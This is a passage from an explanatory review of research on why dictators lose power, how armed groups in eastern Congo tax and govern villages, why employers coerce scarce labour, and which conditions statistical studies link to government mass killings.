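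Treisman tested five theories in which rulers choose democracy deliberately. Four correspond to models described earlier, in which the elite extends the vote to head off a revolt, motivate soldiers, get public goods instead of patronage, or recruit voters against a rival faction. The fifth comes from the political scientist Dankwart Rustow, who thought democracy emerges as a "great compromise" between groups that have fought for a long time without either side winning.

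At least one of the five theories fitted 22 to 39 per cent of cases, depending on which of the eight definitions was used, with an average of 29 per cent. Rustow's theory fitted the most cases, 12 to 24 per cent, including the pact that Venezuela's parties signed in 1958. The theories about revolt, soldiers and rival factions each fitted about 5 per cent on average, and the one about patronage fitted 1 or 2 per cent.

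Acemoglu and Robinson's theory about revolt scores low, even though popular mobilization came before 75 to 84 per cent of the democratizations, because the theory requires much more than mobilization. The protesters have to want redistribution, and the existing elite has to respond by giving them political rights. Money must then move from rich to poor, the protesters must go home, and the elite must not take everything back soon afterwards.

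Most cases depart from this theory at some step. In Paris in 1848, the crowd overthrew the king, and journalists, socialist agitators and a poet, none of them from the old elite, then declared a republic. In Armenia in 1997–98, the quarrel was over the territory of Nagorno-Karabakh. Poland's Communists brought the opposition movement Solidarity into politics partly to win its support for painful price reforms, which is close to the opposite of buying people off. Treisman rated only one case, South Africa in 1994, as "very probably" fitting the theory.

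Between 23 and 45 per cent of the transitions happened during a war, a civil war or a serious threat of one, but rulers seldom gave people rights in return for fighting. Italy may be an exception, since historians often link its extension of the vote in 1912 to the conscripts then fighting in Libya. More often, defeat discredited the rulers, as it did Argentina's generals after the Falklands War, or an occupying power installed democracy, as the United States did in Japan. Treisman's cases mostly support the view that rulers share power because a lost war leaves them weak, rather than because they need soldiers.

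### Ten ways to lose a country

Treisman defines a mistake as a choice with a lower expected payoff than another feasible option, calculated from the real probabilities rather than the ruler's beliefs. A dictator who reasons perfectly from bad information can therefore make a mistake, and a good bet that loses doesn't count as one. Treisman also doesn't assume that every leader puts power first, so a ruler who steps aside to avoid bloodshed, or because he expects to win the elections, has made no mistake.

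At least one mistake probably contributed to 67 to 85 per cent of the democratizations (74 per cent on average). In another 3 per cent, the ruler fell before any reform began, without having made a clear mistake. *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman's essay for general readers in Asterisk, cites Ecuador in the 1930s as a case where it is hard to think of anything that would have saved the president. The Depression had wrecked the economy, and strikes and street protests forced him to resign.

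In the remaining 23 per cent of cases, the ruler seems to have introduced democracy deliberately. In about two thirds of those, he had a reason outside the five theories, such as foreign pressure.

Treisman sorted the mistakes into ten types. The shares here are averages across his eight definitions, and they add up to more than 74 per cent because half of all episodes involved two or more mistakes.

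| Mistake | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding too much | 10% | General Abboud of Sudan allowed free debates so that students could let off steam, and was out of office within weeks |
| Conceding too little | 13% | Louis-Philippe of France refused to add even 50,000 voters, and lost his throne in 1848 |
| Repressing too harshly | 22% | The shooting of several students and a professor in Bangladesh in 1990 set off nationwide protests |
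| Repressing or watching too little | 12% | Some leaders went on holiday while unrest spread |
| Failing in domestic policy | 18% | Haiti's "Baby Doc" Duvalier televised his wife's opulent ball to a hungry country, and riots followed |
| Mishandling a vote | 22% | General Pinochet of Chile held a plebiscite that he was certain he would win |
| Dividing civilian supporters | 15% | Juan Perón of Argentina picked a fight with the Catholic bishops, whose church had helped him win office |
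| Antagonizing the army | 26% | General Stroessner of Paraguay groomed a son whom the officers distrusted, then left disloyal officers in command of troops |
| Trusting the wrong person | 8% | General Franco of Spain chose Prince Juan Carlos as his successor |
| Blundering abroad | 17% | General Galtieri of Argentina invaded the Falklands, sure that Britain would not fight |

Many rulers made several mistakes, so a sceptic could reject one or two per case, often without changing how the case is classified. Treisman also had a research assistant code 14 randomly chosen episodes without seeing his results. Both found mistakes in 12 of the 14. This is only modest reassurance, since the assistant used the sources Treisman had selected.

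The overall result also changed little between versions. Treisman's working paper, which used six definitions and 267 episodes, reported mistakes in 66 to 85 per cent of cases and a fit with some deliberate-choice theory in 24 to 36 per cent. The figures for individual types of mistake changed more. For example, the share of cases in which the ruler had avoidably antagonized his army or security services was 26 to 36 per cent in the working paper and 19 to 30 per cent in the final one. The claim that rulers made mistakes therefore seems more reliable than the breakdown by type of mistake.

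Mistakes also became a more common factor over time, contributing to 59 per cent of democratizations up to 1926 and 79 per cent of those since 1963. The deliberate-choice theories do best in the early period, when at least one of them fitted nearly half of the cases. They were mostly developed to explain that period, and a theory based on nineteenth-century Britain may not apply well to later periods or other countries.

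### How often the threat came from below

Other researchers have asked more narrowly whether pressure from the poor pushed elites out. In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman (2012) examined every transition to democracy between 1980 and 2000 in two databases. They counted a case as "distributive conflict" if economically disadvantaged people, or groups representing them, threatened the rulers with demands for redistribution, and if the growing burden of repressing those demands appeared to have pushed the rulers to compromise or give up power. The evidence for the second condition was usually just that the rulers withdrew after mass protests.

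By this standard, distributive conflict was involved in 36 of 65 transitions in one database and 33 of 57 in the other. A later book extended the count to 78 transitions through 2008. Treisman, summarizing this article and the book, also puts the share at about half.

Haggard and Kaufman wrote their rules to give the theory the benefit of the doubt, and they admit that many cases scrape through. In Niger, the military ruler agreed to a national conference, which took over the government and organized elections. The protests that pushed him came mainly from a union of 39,000 civil servants and from a student union, at a time when the International Monetary Fund was demanding austerity. These were some of the better-off people in a very poor country. When Haggard and Kaufman moved all such doubtful cases to the other column, the share fell to 29 per cent in the first database and, they report,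 to about 31 per cent in the second. (Their own list of doubtful cases implies 35 per cent for the second, which makes little difference.)

Transitions also happened at every level of inequality, though Acemoglu and Robinson had expected them mostly at middle levels. About three in ten occurred in the most unequal third of developing countries, and most of those involved distributive conflict.

In over 40 per cent of the transitions, pressure from the poor played little or no part. Foreign troops decided some of them, as in Panama in 1989. In Haiti in 1994, the military ruler negotiated his exit while a force of 21,000 prepared to land. Elsewhere one part of the elite pushed out another, as when Stroessner's second-in-command overthrew him with the help of a ruling-party faction that wanted to stay in power without him. Some rulers opened up the political system because they thought they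 could control what came next.

A transition on Haggard and Kaufman's list does not necessarily mean that people's lives improved. El Salvador counts as a transition in 1984, but death squads kept terrorizing the opposition. The nominally democratic governments that took over in Honduras in 1982 and Guatemala in 1986 repressed social movements that wanted redistribution more harshly than before.

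Treisman also summarizes two studies of earlier periods. David Art, in an unpublished 2012 paper, examined whether fear of revolution had prompted the elite to extend the vote in 16 Western democratizations of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He found significant evidence of this in two cases and ambiguous support in three more. Adam Przeworski, in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), analysed 348 franchise extensions around the world and found that they were more frequent after political unrest. He found little or no statistical support for the idea that elites extended the vote to reduce patronage or to motivate soldiers.

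Unrest can make reform more likely without being the reason for most reforms, so these two results need not conflict. Researchers can study the effect of unrest by looking at revolutions abroad, which may frighten a king before his own subjects have done anything. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, describes a study by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen of European countries between 1820 and 1938. A revolution was associated with a 75 per cent increase in the odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries, and the link was stronger for countries close to the revolution in geography or language. In 1848 the king of Denmark had news of the fighting in Vienna and Berlin, and on 21 March he offered a liberal constitution to the crowds outside his palace before they could turn violent.

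An increase of 75 per cent sounds enormous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country with quiet neighbours has a 4 per cent chance of suffrage reform in any year. Raising the odds by 75 per cent lifts that chance to about 6.8 per cent. If a revolution breaks out nearby in one year out of five, the average chance of reform is:

(0.2 × 6.8) + (0.8 × 4) = 4.56 per cent

Without any revolutions, the rate of reform would be 4 per cent instead of 4.56, so revolutions would account for only about one reform in eight. Aidt and Jensen could therefore be right that fear of revolution causes reform, even if Art found it clearly at work in only two of 16 cases.

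Aidt and colleagues also describe a study of sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, in which Aidt and Gabriel Leon measured threat by domestic riots. Because a failing government may cause both riots and reform, they looked at riots that followed droughts, which governments don't cause. They found that the effect of drought on riots raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. This method works only if drought affects politics solely through riots. A drought that empties the treasury could also leave a ruler unable to pay his soldiers, and he might then concede even if nobody rioted.

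### Rioters in England and rebels in Russia

Comparing places within one country removes some of these problems, because every place has the same king, laws and newspapers. In the Swing riots, in the second half of 1830, farm labourers across southern England rose against their employers, burning hayricks and smashing the threshing machines that had replaced their winter work. The riots fell between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the parliament elected in 1831 passed the Great Reform Act, which widened the franchise.

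Aidt and colleagues summarize a study in which Aidt and Raphael Franck asked whether constituencies with riots nearby were more likely to elect a politician who favoured reform in 1831. A district with angry labourers might have had reform-minded voters anyway, so comparing places with and without riots would not have been enough to isolate the riots' effect. But the riots spread from village to village along the roads as people talked to their neighbours, so a constituency's exposure depended partly on a road network that had existed long before the riots. Aidt and Franck used the differences in exposure that came from the road network. They also matched constituencies that were similar in other ways.

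They concluded that without the riots, the two pro-reform parties would not have won a majority in the House of Commons, and the reform process would most likely have stopped. This is much better evidence than Earl Grey's speech about preventing revolution, because it does not depend on a politician's account of his own motives. But it isn't conclusive. Pamphlets and speakers travel on good roads as well as rioters, so well-connected places might have moved towards reform for other reasons.

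Dower, Finkel, Gehlbach and Nafziger (2018), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, found something close to the reverse in Russia. Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861 and in 1864 set up the zemstvos, elected local assemblies that managed services such as roads and schools. The government divided each district's seats among peasants, landowners and townspeople, and the peasants' share varied by district. Dower and colleagues compared that share with how often the district's peasants had rebelled in the years before the reform.

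Peasants got less representation where they had rebelled more. The records of unrest are patchy, and other things could have influenced both unrest and seats, but the result held when the study relied on variation in unrest that came from each district's history of serfdom and its religious divisions.

One possible reason that riots helped reform in England but cost the rebels seats in Russia is how often people rebelled. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite gives the vote to people who can seldom threaten it, and not to those who can do so often. The Swing riots were a sudden outbreak, whereas the Russian study measured how frequent unrest had been over a decade or so. Dower and colleagues point out that their main result fits this prediction, which few other theories make. But they also found that redistribution in later years did not follow the pattern that the model's commitment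 problem implies, so the model's explanation may be wrong even though its prediction fits the result.

It also matters who made the decision. In England the riots influenced people who could already vote, most of whom had property to lose, and these voters elected members of parliament to deal with the problem nationally. In Russia the tsar's government decided how many seats the rebellious peasants would get in their own district's assembly. An official who feared those peasants had an obvious reason to keep them out, whatever the government thought of reform in general.

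The two results are also more similar than they look, because the poorest rebels gained little or no power in either country. In England, their rebellion helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote mainly to middle-class men with enough property. The labourers who had burned the ricks still could not vote long after the riots ended.

### The rulers who held on

Treisman's list has a serious gap because it contains only rulers who lost or shared power. To know whether mistakes bring rulers down, we would also need to know how often surviving rulers make them. Rulers probably seldom govern for three years without making an avoidable mistake.

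Treisman's data are compatible with mistakes being either a minor or a major influence on democratization. If the same methods found comparable mistakes in 60 per cent of three-year periods among dictators who stayed in power, his average of 74 per cent would make mistakes only about 1.2 times as common before a democratization as at other times (74/60). If they found mistakes in 20 per cent of those periods, the ratio would be 3.7. Treisman makes no general causal claims, and he acknowledges that studying only successes limits what he can learn about why leaders make mistakes.

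The same gap makes Treisman's test unfair to the theories. A ruler who calculates that he would lose little by repression and crushes the protests behaves as Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts, but he never appears on a list of democratizations. Treisman's figure of about 5 per cent is therefore evidence against the model as an explanation of how democracy usually arrives, but it does not measure how many rulers calculate as the model assumes.

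Aidt and Jensen avoid this problem because their data include all the years in which nothing happened. *The Strategic Origins of Electoral Authoritarianism* (2017) also avoids it, since it covers autocracies without multiparty elections from 1946 to 2010, including those that never introduced them. It argues that autocrats weigh the international incentives to hold elections against the costs and risks of controlling them. The rulers it describes are also calculating, but they are deciding whether to hold elections they expect to manage, which is a much smaller step than handing over power.

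Hindsight also makes mistakes hard to identify, because a historian who knows that a ruler fell can usually find an error somewhere in the story. Louis-Philippe's mistake was refusing to make concessions, while Mikhail Gorbachev's was making them, in the hope of reviving the Soviet Communist Party, and he lost his country. Treisman tried to limit this problem by using "maybe" when in doubt and by excluding about 7 per cent of the possible mistakes, because avoiding them would have required too much earlier history to be different. Some of his examples are hard to dispute. Days before Nicolae Ceaușescu fell, Romanian state television was broadcasting one of his rallies live when the crowd began to boo him, and it did not have to show the rally live. It is much less certain that Louis-Philippe could have survived by adding 50,000 voters.

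It is also easier for a case to count as a democratization by mistake, which takes any one of ten mistakes at any point in a process that may have lasted years, than as Acemoglu and Robinson's kind, which has to meet a series of conditions. Some cases are both. On average, 19 per cent of episodes fitted one of the deliberate-choice theories and also involved a mistake. In Chile, for example, Pinochet miscalculated when he held his plebiscite, and afterwards he deliberately bargained for protections for the army.

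Accounts of Turkey's return to civilian rule in 1983 differ depending on which events the researcher emphasizes. Haggard and Kaufman describe generals who gave up power on their own terms, after vetoing most of the new parties and designing institutions that gave them a veto over crucial policies. Treisman describes the same generals as sliding down a slippery slope, and quotes their leader, Kenan Evren, complaining that opposition parties "sprang up like mushrooms". Both descriptions seem fair, since the generals chose to hold the election but the result surprised them.

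Unrest can also bring repression instead of reform, and studies of reform are likely to miss this because a dataset of suffrage reforms records a crushed uprising as a year in which nothing changed. The economist Roger Congleton, whose objection Aidt and colleagues quote, points out that most countries have had large demonstrations that led to no obvious reform. He adds that European governments adopted their liberal reforms through the existing rules for amending the constitution, often without a large revolt beforehand. The revolutions of 1848 frightened the Danish king into offering a constitution, which such a dataset counts as a success. But according to the political scientist Kurt Weyland, whose work Treisman describes, the fall of the French king Louis-Philippe also convinced people in quite different conditions elsewhere that they could do the same, and their rulers crushed them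 when they took to the streets.

### Wanting to keep power and losing it anyway

Nearly all of this evidence suggests that rulers want to stay in power. Galtieri said in 1981 that earlier military governments had wrongly thought elections were the solution, and that his must not repeat the mistake. Louis-Philippe told his minister that he could not part with his majority. Even rulers who conceded deliberately were often trying to save what they could. The claim that the powerful won't give up power is mostly right as a description of what rulers intend.

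It does much worse as a prediction, since some or all of that power changed hands 270 times in two centuries. Rulers who wanted to keep everything misjudged a general, an election or a war. A ruler's determination is only one of several things that decide whether he stays in power, and he controls few of the others.

Some rulers wanted power less, or wanted it for something else. Juan Carlos cared more about preserving the monarchy than the dictatorship, and thought the monarchy needed modern political institutions. In *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (2015), Treisman found that reform-minded autocrats tend either to democratize or to lose power fairly quickly, so those who last a long time are rarely reformers. If so, the best-known dictators make rulers seem more uniformly determined to keep power than they are, because those willing to give it up did not stay long enough to become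 famous. The study also found that rising incomes tend to bring a breakthrough to democracy only after the sitting dictator has left, so a change of leader can matter a great deal.

Treisman's list of mistakes complicates the claim that a ruler who is desperate to keep power will treat people badly, because the rulers who fell had more often been too harsh with protesters than too lenient. Excessive violence contributed to 22 per cent of the transitions and a refusal to concede to 13 per cent, while excessive concessions contributed to 10 per cent and too little repression or surveillance to 12 per cent. Many of the rulers who fell would have had a better chance of staying in power if they had been milder.

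But the list includes only rulers who fell, so it would leave out one who shot protesters and then governed for another twenty years.

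## Statistical studies of taxation, forced labour and killing

*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) studies how armed groups that held power in eastern Congo chose to treat the people under them. The central government lost direct control of much of the region in the 1990s, and militias, foreign-backed rebels and soldiers working for their own profit took over villages and mines. Sánchez de la Sierra assembled yearly records, starting in 1995, of what these groups did in 650 places.

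### Armed groups that settle down in Congo

Some militias governed in detail. By 2017 one of them, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators, controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults. It had a logo and an anthem. It counted the population to collect a monthly poll tax, sold mining permits, and charged businesses a 10 per cent tax on turnover, a rate it chose to compete with the Congolese state's. It also punished theft, sexual offences and tax evasion.

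Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra studied why armed groups settle in some parts of Congo and not in others, using two sudden changes in mineral prices that had nothing to do with the country. In 2000 Sony announced the PlayStation 2, a games console that used coltan, and speculators drove the mineral's price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply later in the decade, especially after 2006.

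Coltan is bulky, so miners cannot hide it. When its price rose, armed groups settled at the mines, mostly those near airports, where they taxed the output and protected the miners from other groups. Gold is easier to hide because a day's output fits in a pocket. When its price rose, the groups settled in the villages where the miners' families lived and spent the money, and taxed what they could see there. They sold work permits, taxed each person, charged traders in the food market, and set up offices and courts to support this system. In the villages around the coltan mines, by contrast, groups that could now tax ore dismantled the administrations they already had.

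This is a real-world example of Olson's stationary bandit. The groups presumably wanted money just as much before the prices changed, but afterwards a different way of ruling earned them the most.

Sánchez de la Sierra had no direct record of household incomes, so he judged how households fared by what they owned, whether they held weddings and whether people moved in or out. By these measures, taxed households did better under a settled armed group if it was a local militia or part of the Congolese army, but no better if it came from outside. To check that the militias had not picked villages that were about to prosper anyway, he used a peace agreement that removed some groups from some places at a particular time.

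So prices explain where the groups settled, but how people fared also depended on who ruled them. Sánchez de la Sierra attributes this to militias and soldiers having some concern for the population and outsiders having none. That is plausible, but a local militia may also expect to stay longer, or may know better what a village can afford, and either would make its taxes easier to live with.

A follow-up study tested more directly whether expecting to stay affects how armed groups treat villagers. By 2009 the groups were taxing and protecting many remote villages, but an international military operation then permanently stopped them from collecting taxes. *On the Ends of the State*, by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, reports that the same groups began violently robbing the same villages. The later version, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, by Henn, Mastaki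 Mugaruka and colleagues, draws an uncomfortable lesson for governments: the operation weakened the rebels' hold on the villagers, as intended, but in doing so exposed the villagers to plunder. A forecast based only on the groups' greed, or on their desire to keep their territory, would have missed the change.

### Scarce workers and forced labour

A group that taxes miners needs them to keep digging, and may prefer that they have no choice. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar argued that the powerful have the strongest reason to hold people by force when workers are scarce and land is plentiful.

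Suppose a man farming for himself on free land grows 10 sacks of grain a year. A landowner with similar land must pay him at least 10 sacks, which is everything he grows, so the landowner earns nothing. If the landowner can stop the man from leaving, he can feed him on 4 sacks and keep the other 6, less the cost of guarding him. In a crowded country, a man with no land will work for little more than his food, so the landowner doesn't need guards. Domar concluded that a country may have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do no farm work, but not all three.

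His main case was Russia. The state conquered huge areas of farmland in the sixteenth century and gave estates to the cavalrymen it depended on. The peasants moved to the new land, leaving the cavalrymen with nobody to work their estates. Over several decades the government restricted the peasants' right to move, and the law code of 1649 abolished it.

Domar knew that England was a counterexample. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of the people of western Europe in the fourteenth century, which made workers very scarce, and English landowners tried to hold wages down by law. Yet serfdom in England kept declining and nearly disappeared over the next century and a half.

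Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which both outcomes can happen. An employer can spend money on force, such as guards or a friendly magistrate, to make it worse for a worker to refuse his terms. The harder he wants people to work, the more he would otherwise have to pay them, so the more he saves by using force.

Scarcity then has two effects. When there are fewer workers, what they produce becomes more valuable, so employers want more work out of each and use more force to get it. But scarce workers may also have somewhere better to go, such as a town or a rival estate that is short of workers. Employers then find hard work harder to get, settle for less of it, and gain less from force. Which effect is larger depends on how good the alternatives are. An English serf who ran away after the plague could often find another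 lord who would take him on without questions, whereas in Russia the state hunted runaways and sent them back.

In *Was Domar Right?* (2017), Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie tested the idea on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia, using records from 1757. The villages were all in one country under the same laws, which removes many of the political differences that make it hard to compare England with Russia. Landlords extracted more forced labour where there was more land per worker, as Domar expected, although the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. But Bohemian serfs could not lawfully leave without their lord's permission, so the study mostly shows how labour scarcity affects people whose alternatives are already bad.

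Industrial Britain is a better test of whether free workers are exempt. Until 1875, a British worker who left his job before his contract ended had committed a crime. *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman, 2013) reports about 10,000 prosecutions a year between 1858 and 1875. Employers in textiles, iron and coal prosecuted more often when demand for their goods rose, which was when they most needed their workers and the workers could most easily have found better pay elsewhere. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in the counties that had prosecuted more people.

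The people who coerced the workers in these studies did so partly because the workers were valuable to them. A ruler who depends on a population's labour has a reason to keep people alive and working, but can also have a reason to stop them from leaving by force.

A ruler who depends on his subjects' labour may still kill some of them. Sparta's citizens did not farm and could not have survived without the helots, a captive population that the historian Cartledge describes as far outnumbering the free. The Spartans nonetheless used systematic violence against the helots and, as Ober and Weingast note, justified it by declaring war on them every year. A master who needs a workforce does not need every worker in it, and where the workers greatly outnumber him he may think that a few murders will keep the rest obedient. But he cannot kill most of them without losing the labour he depends on.

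### When killing pays

A *mass killing* is the killing of large numbers of defenceless people outside combat with enemy forces. Researchers often count only cases with at least 50,000 deaths. One widely used list includes about 50 mass killings between the Second World War and 2010, with 12 to 25 million deaths in total.

In *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) asked when a ruling group that cares only about money would carry out mass killings. Their answer depends on a trade-off, because each death leaves one fewer person to claim a share of the country's income but also one fewer taxpayer.

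In the model, two groups share a country, and the one in power controls the state's revenue. This revenue comes from taxes on what people produce and from *resource rents*, which are income from things like oil that need few workers to produce. The ruling group would like to keep it all, but it has to give the other group a minimum share that depends on that group's size. The threat of rebellion, democratic rules, or foreign governments that make aid conditional on fair treatment may force it to share.

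Write *N* for the population, *B* for the number of people outside the ruling group and *M* for the number the rulers kill or drive out. Each person produces *y* and pays a fraction *t* of it in tax, and resource rents are *E*. The fairness rule is λ: at 1 the excluded group must get its full share per head, and at 0 it can be left with nothing. The ruling group then keeps:

[1 − λ(*B* − *M*)/(*N* − *M*)] × [*ty*(*N* − *M*) + *E*]

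The first bracket is the rulers' share of the revenue, which rises as they kill. The second is the revenue itself, which falls.

An invented example illustrates how the balance shifts. There are 100 people, 60 of them in the ruling group, and the tax rate is 20 per cent. The table compares killing nobody in the ruled group with killing half of the 40 people in it.

| Output per person | Resource rents | Fairness rule (λ) | Rulers keep if they kill nobody | Rulers keep if they kill 20 |
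|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 24 | 22.8 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.5 | 80 | 84 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.5 | 144 | 140 |
| 1 | 80 | 0 | 100 | 96 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 19.2 | 20.2 |

In the first row, most revenue comes from taxes, so rulers lose more than they save by killing taxpayers. When rents rise to 80, killing becomes profitable because oil revenue continues and fewer people have a claim on it. If everyone becomes five times as productive, killing is unprofitable again, because each victim would have paid five times as much tax. In the model, killing is never profitable without resource rents.

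The last two rows are the most disturbing. Rulers who may leave the others with nothing have no financial reason to kill them even when rents are high, but if the rulers must share almost equally, killing pays even when rents are low. More generally, killing can pay only if λ is larger than the fraction of state revenue that comes from taxes. Esteban and colleagues conclude that outsiders who force a brutal government to treat a minority more fairly may give it a reason to get rid of the minority instead. This is in tension with the models in which the vote protects the poor. Votes and guaranteed shares of the oil money are both claims that depend on how many people hold them, so a ruler who expects to honour such claims next year can reduce them by reducing the number of people now.

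The model also implies that rulers kill either nobody or as many as they can. With output per person still at 1, λ still at 0.5 and rents at 25, the rulers keep 36 if they kill nobody, 35.8 if they kill 10 people, 36.2 if they kill 30 and 37 if they kill all 40. Killing fewer than 25 people leaves them worse off than killing nobody, so they would not start if they were sure that foreign troops would stop them before 25 deaths. Esteban and colleagues therefore think that foreign governments do better to threaten intervention against massacres than to press for fair shares.

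They see these conditions in Darfur, in western Sudan, where government-backed militias began mass killings in 2003. Sudan was becoming an important oil producer, its people were poor, peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised the prospect of elections, and foreign governments were clearly reluctant to send troops. Estimates of the dead range from 70,000 to 400,000, and about 1.8 million of the region's 6.5 million people fled.

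The model may also explain why governments commit mass killings mainly against their own populations. Between 1960 and 2000, 50 out of 152 civil wars involved mass killings, and none of the 23 wars between states did. People across a border have no claim on the government's revenue, so killing them does not increase anybody's share. Another possible explanation is that civil wars are more often guerrilla wars, in which soldiers find it hard to tell fighters from civilians.

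Like the rulers in the earlier models, this ruling group has no hatred or scruples, and killing people costs it only the taxes they would have paid. Its security and selfishness are the same in all five rows of the table, but it kills in only two.

### Does power itself kill?

The political scientist Rudolph Rummel offered a much simpler explanation in 1994, writing that "power kills; absolute power kills absolutely". He estimated that governments killed almost 170 million civilians between 1900 and 1987, and found that autocracies killed far more of them than democracies did. His numbers are controversial, but several later researchers also found that autocracies were more likely to commit mass killings.

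Rummel claims that rulers are more dangerous when they have more power and fewer courts, newspapers or elections to stop them. His claim does not depend on how badly they want power. If he was entirely right, a dictator who had little interest in power would still be more dangerous than a democratic prime minister who craved it.

Esteban and colleagues checked the result with data on most of the world's countries from 1960 to 2007. They began with a simple comparison of the kind that earlier researchers had made, and got the same answer. Democracy scores run from −10 to +10, and each extra point went with a fall of 0.11 in the logarithm of the odds of mass killing. Over the whole scale that makes the odds about nine times as high in the most autocratic countries as in the most democratic:

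*e*^(0.11 × 20) ≈ 9

They then ran stricter versions of the test. In the first, the estimate fell from 0.11 to 0.01, which would make the odds only about a fifth higher, a difference that chance could easily produce. By contrast, a high ratio of oil production to national income was associated with more mass killing in every version that included it.

The main reason for the change is that mass killings tend to last for years. If a dictatorship kills people for eight years, the simple comparison counts eight pieces of evidence against dictatorship, although the government may have made only one decision. The stricter versions either account for whether a mass killing was already under way the year before or count only the years when one began. They also treat records from the same country as related and control for more features of each country, including trade, population density and whether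 the head of government is a military officer.

Autocracy may still make mass killing more likely. Rule by a military officer was associated with roughly three times the odds of mass killing, and officers seldom run democracies. If autocracies kill partly because soldiers run them, controlling for military rule hides some of autocracy's effect. The estimate for autocracy is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about a quarter of the odds in the most democratic countries to nearly six times those odds. In the same paper's analysis of ethnic groups rather than countries, democracy is significant again, and each additional point on the democracy scale is associated with a fall of about a third in the odds that the army massacres members of a minority.

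So the paper weakens Rummel's evidence more than it weakens his claim. But his slogan has another problem, since most autocracies, in most years, do not commit mass killings. Researchers agree that governments do nearly all mass killing, and that rebels kill more civilians when they are strong. Unchecked power makes such killing possible, but it doesn't explain why a government chooses to do it.

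### Which groups become victims

The data on ethnic groups address that question more directly. Esteban and colleagues used a worldwide database of minorities and overlaid maps of each group's territory and of oil and gas fields to calculate how much of that territory had petroleum under it. They then examined which groups suffered military massacres or forced resettlement between 1996 and 2000.

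Groups on oil-rich land were more likely to suffer both. In the main estimate, the odds of massacre were about two and a half times as high for a group with oil and gas under 30 per cent of its territory as for a group with none. Groups that were economically worse off than the rest of the country also faced more massacres, as the model implies, since a government loses little tax revenue by killing people who produce little. A group's complaints about lost autonomy made no clear difference.

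The evidence on the size of the victim group is contradictory. In the 2010 results, larger minorities faced more massacres, which the paper attributes to their being serious contenders for power. A 2014 draft instead reports that small groups on resource-rich land are the most likely victims. The later finding fits the model better, because a ruling group gains more from killing when it is large and the victims are few. Because the result reversed between versions, it should not carry much weight, and it is a poor basis for predicting whether small populations are safer than large ones.

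Some of the other estimates are too large to take literally. In one, having a different religion from the dominant group multiplied the odds of massacre by more than a hundred. The sample contains 657 observations over five years and probably very few massacres, so a handful of cases could produce an estimate that large.

The journal version of *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) lists resource rents, ethnic polarization, constraints on how unequally rulers can share those rents, and low labour productivity as the conditions that make mass killing most likely. The evidence in the 2010 version is strongest for resources and mixed for productivity. Income per person usually stopped mattering in the stricter tests, and earlier work by William Easterly, Roberta Gatti and Sergio Kurlat had found the highest risk in countries with middling incomes, not the poorest ones.

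The claim that fairness can backfire has the least support. Recent moves towards democracy had no clear effect on mass killings. They were associated with more refugees, which fits the theory if governments expel the people they would otherwise have to share with. But the increase was small. A rise of six points on the democracy scale was associated with about 2,900 more refugees the following year, compared with about 33,000 for a civil war. The sociologist Michael Mann makes a similar argument from history, that regimes that have just begun to democratize carry out more murderous ethnic cleansing than stable autocracies do. He argues that today's settled democracies are peaceful partly because they carried out their ethnic cleansing earlier.

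Researchers can't run experiments on any of this, and two of the measures have weaknesses. The oil measure divides oil production by national income, so a country whose economy is collapsing will score higher even if it pumps no extra oil. Collapse may also lead to killing for reasons unrelated to oil money. The other weak measure is a group's economic position. A government that hates a minority may shut it out of jobs and schools for decades before massacring it, in which case the group's poverty is an early result of the hatred and not a separate cause of the massacre.

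Countries also differ in lasting ways that no database records. Researchers usually deal with this by comparing each country only with itself at other times, but Esteban and colleagues could not, because features such as ethnic polarization hardly change from year to year. A government that killed a minority for its oil also looks the same in the data as one that killed a minority out of hatred in a place that happened to have oil.

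### Ideology and guerrilla war

The political scientist Barbara Harff tried to include something closer to motive. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), she asked why 35 of the 126 civil wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997 led to genocide or to *politicide*, the mass murder of political opponents. Every case was a crisis, so all the governments she compared had reason to fear for their survival.

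Using six conditions together, she could tell the two kinds of crisis apart with 74 per cent accuracy. The conditions were autocracy, a low level of foreign trade, the scale of the upheaval, a previous genocide in the same country, a ruling elite drawn mostly from an ethnic minority, and an *exclusionary ideology*, a belief among the rulers in some purpose or principle that justifies persecuting or eliminating certain people.

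Ideology has no place in a model where rulers care only about money. Its link to genocide suggests that what rulers believe about the people they rule matters even when all the rulers feel threatened. Ideology is hard to code fairly because a researcher who knows that a genocide followed will read earlier speeches in that light. But the 91 crises without a genocide are hard to explain if fear of losing power is enough to cause genocide.

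Fear does matter in a more specific way. In *Draining the Sea* (2004), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay studied 147 wars between 1945 and 2000. Mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars, and even more likely when the guerrillas had a lot of active local support or posed a serious military threat. The title comes from Mao Zedong's remark that guerrillas move among the people like fish in water, and refers to how an army that cannot catch guerrillas may attack the civilians they live among.

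The victims in these wars feed, hide and inform the guerrillas, and the government kills them because its enemy depends on them. A population can therefore be in danger because it has some power, which is the opposite of what the usual inference from power to cruelty implies. A ruler who is completely secure against his subjects does not have this reason to kill them.

This fits the part of that inference about wanting to stay in power, since the governments Valentino and his co-authors describe were killing to survive. But the desire to survive led them to massacre only in certain kinds of war. A government facing a conventional army has just as much to lose, but much less to gain by killing villagers, because the army has its own supply lines.

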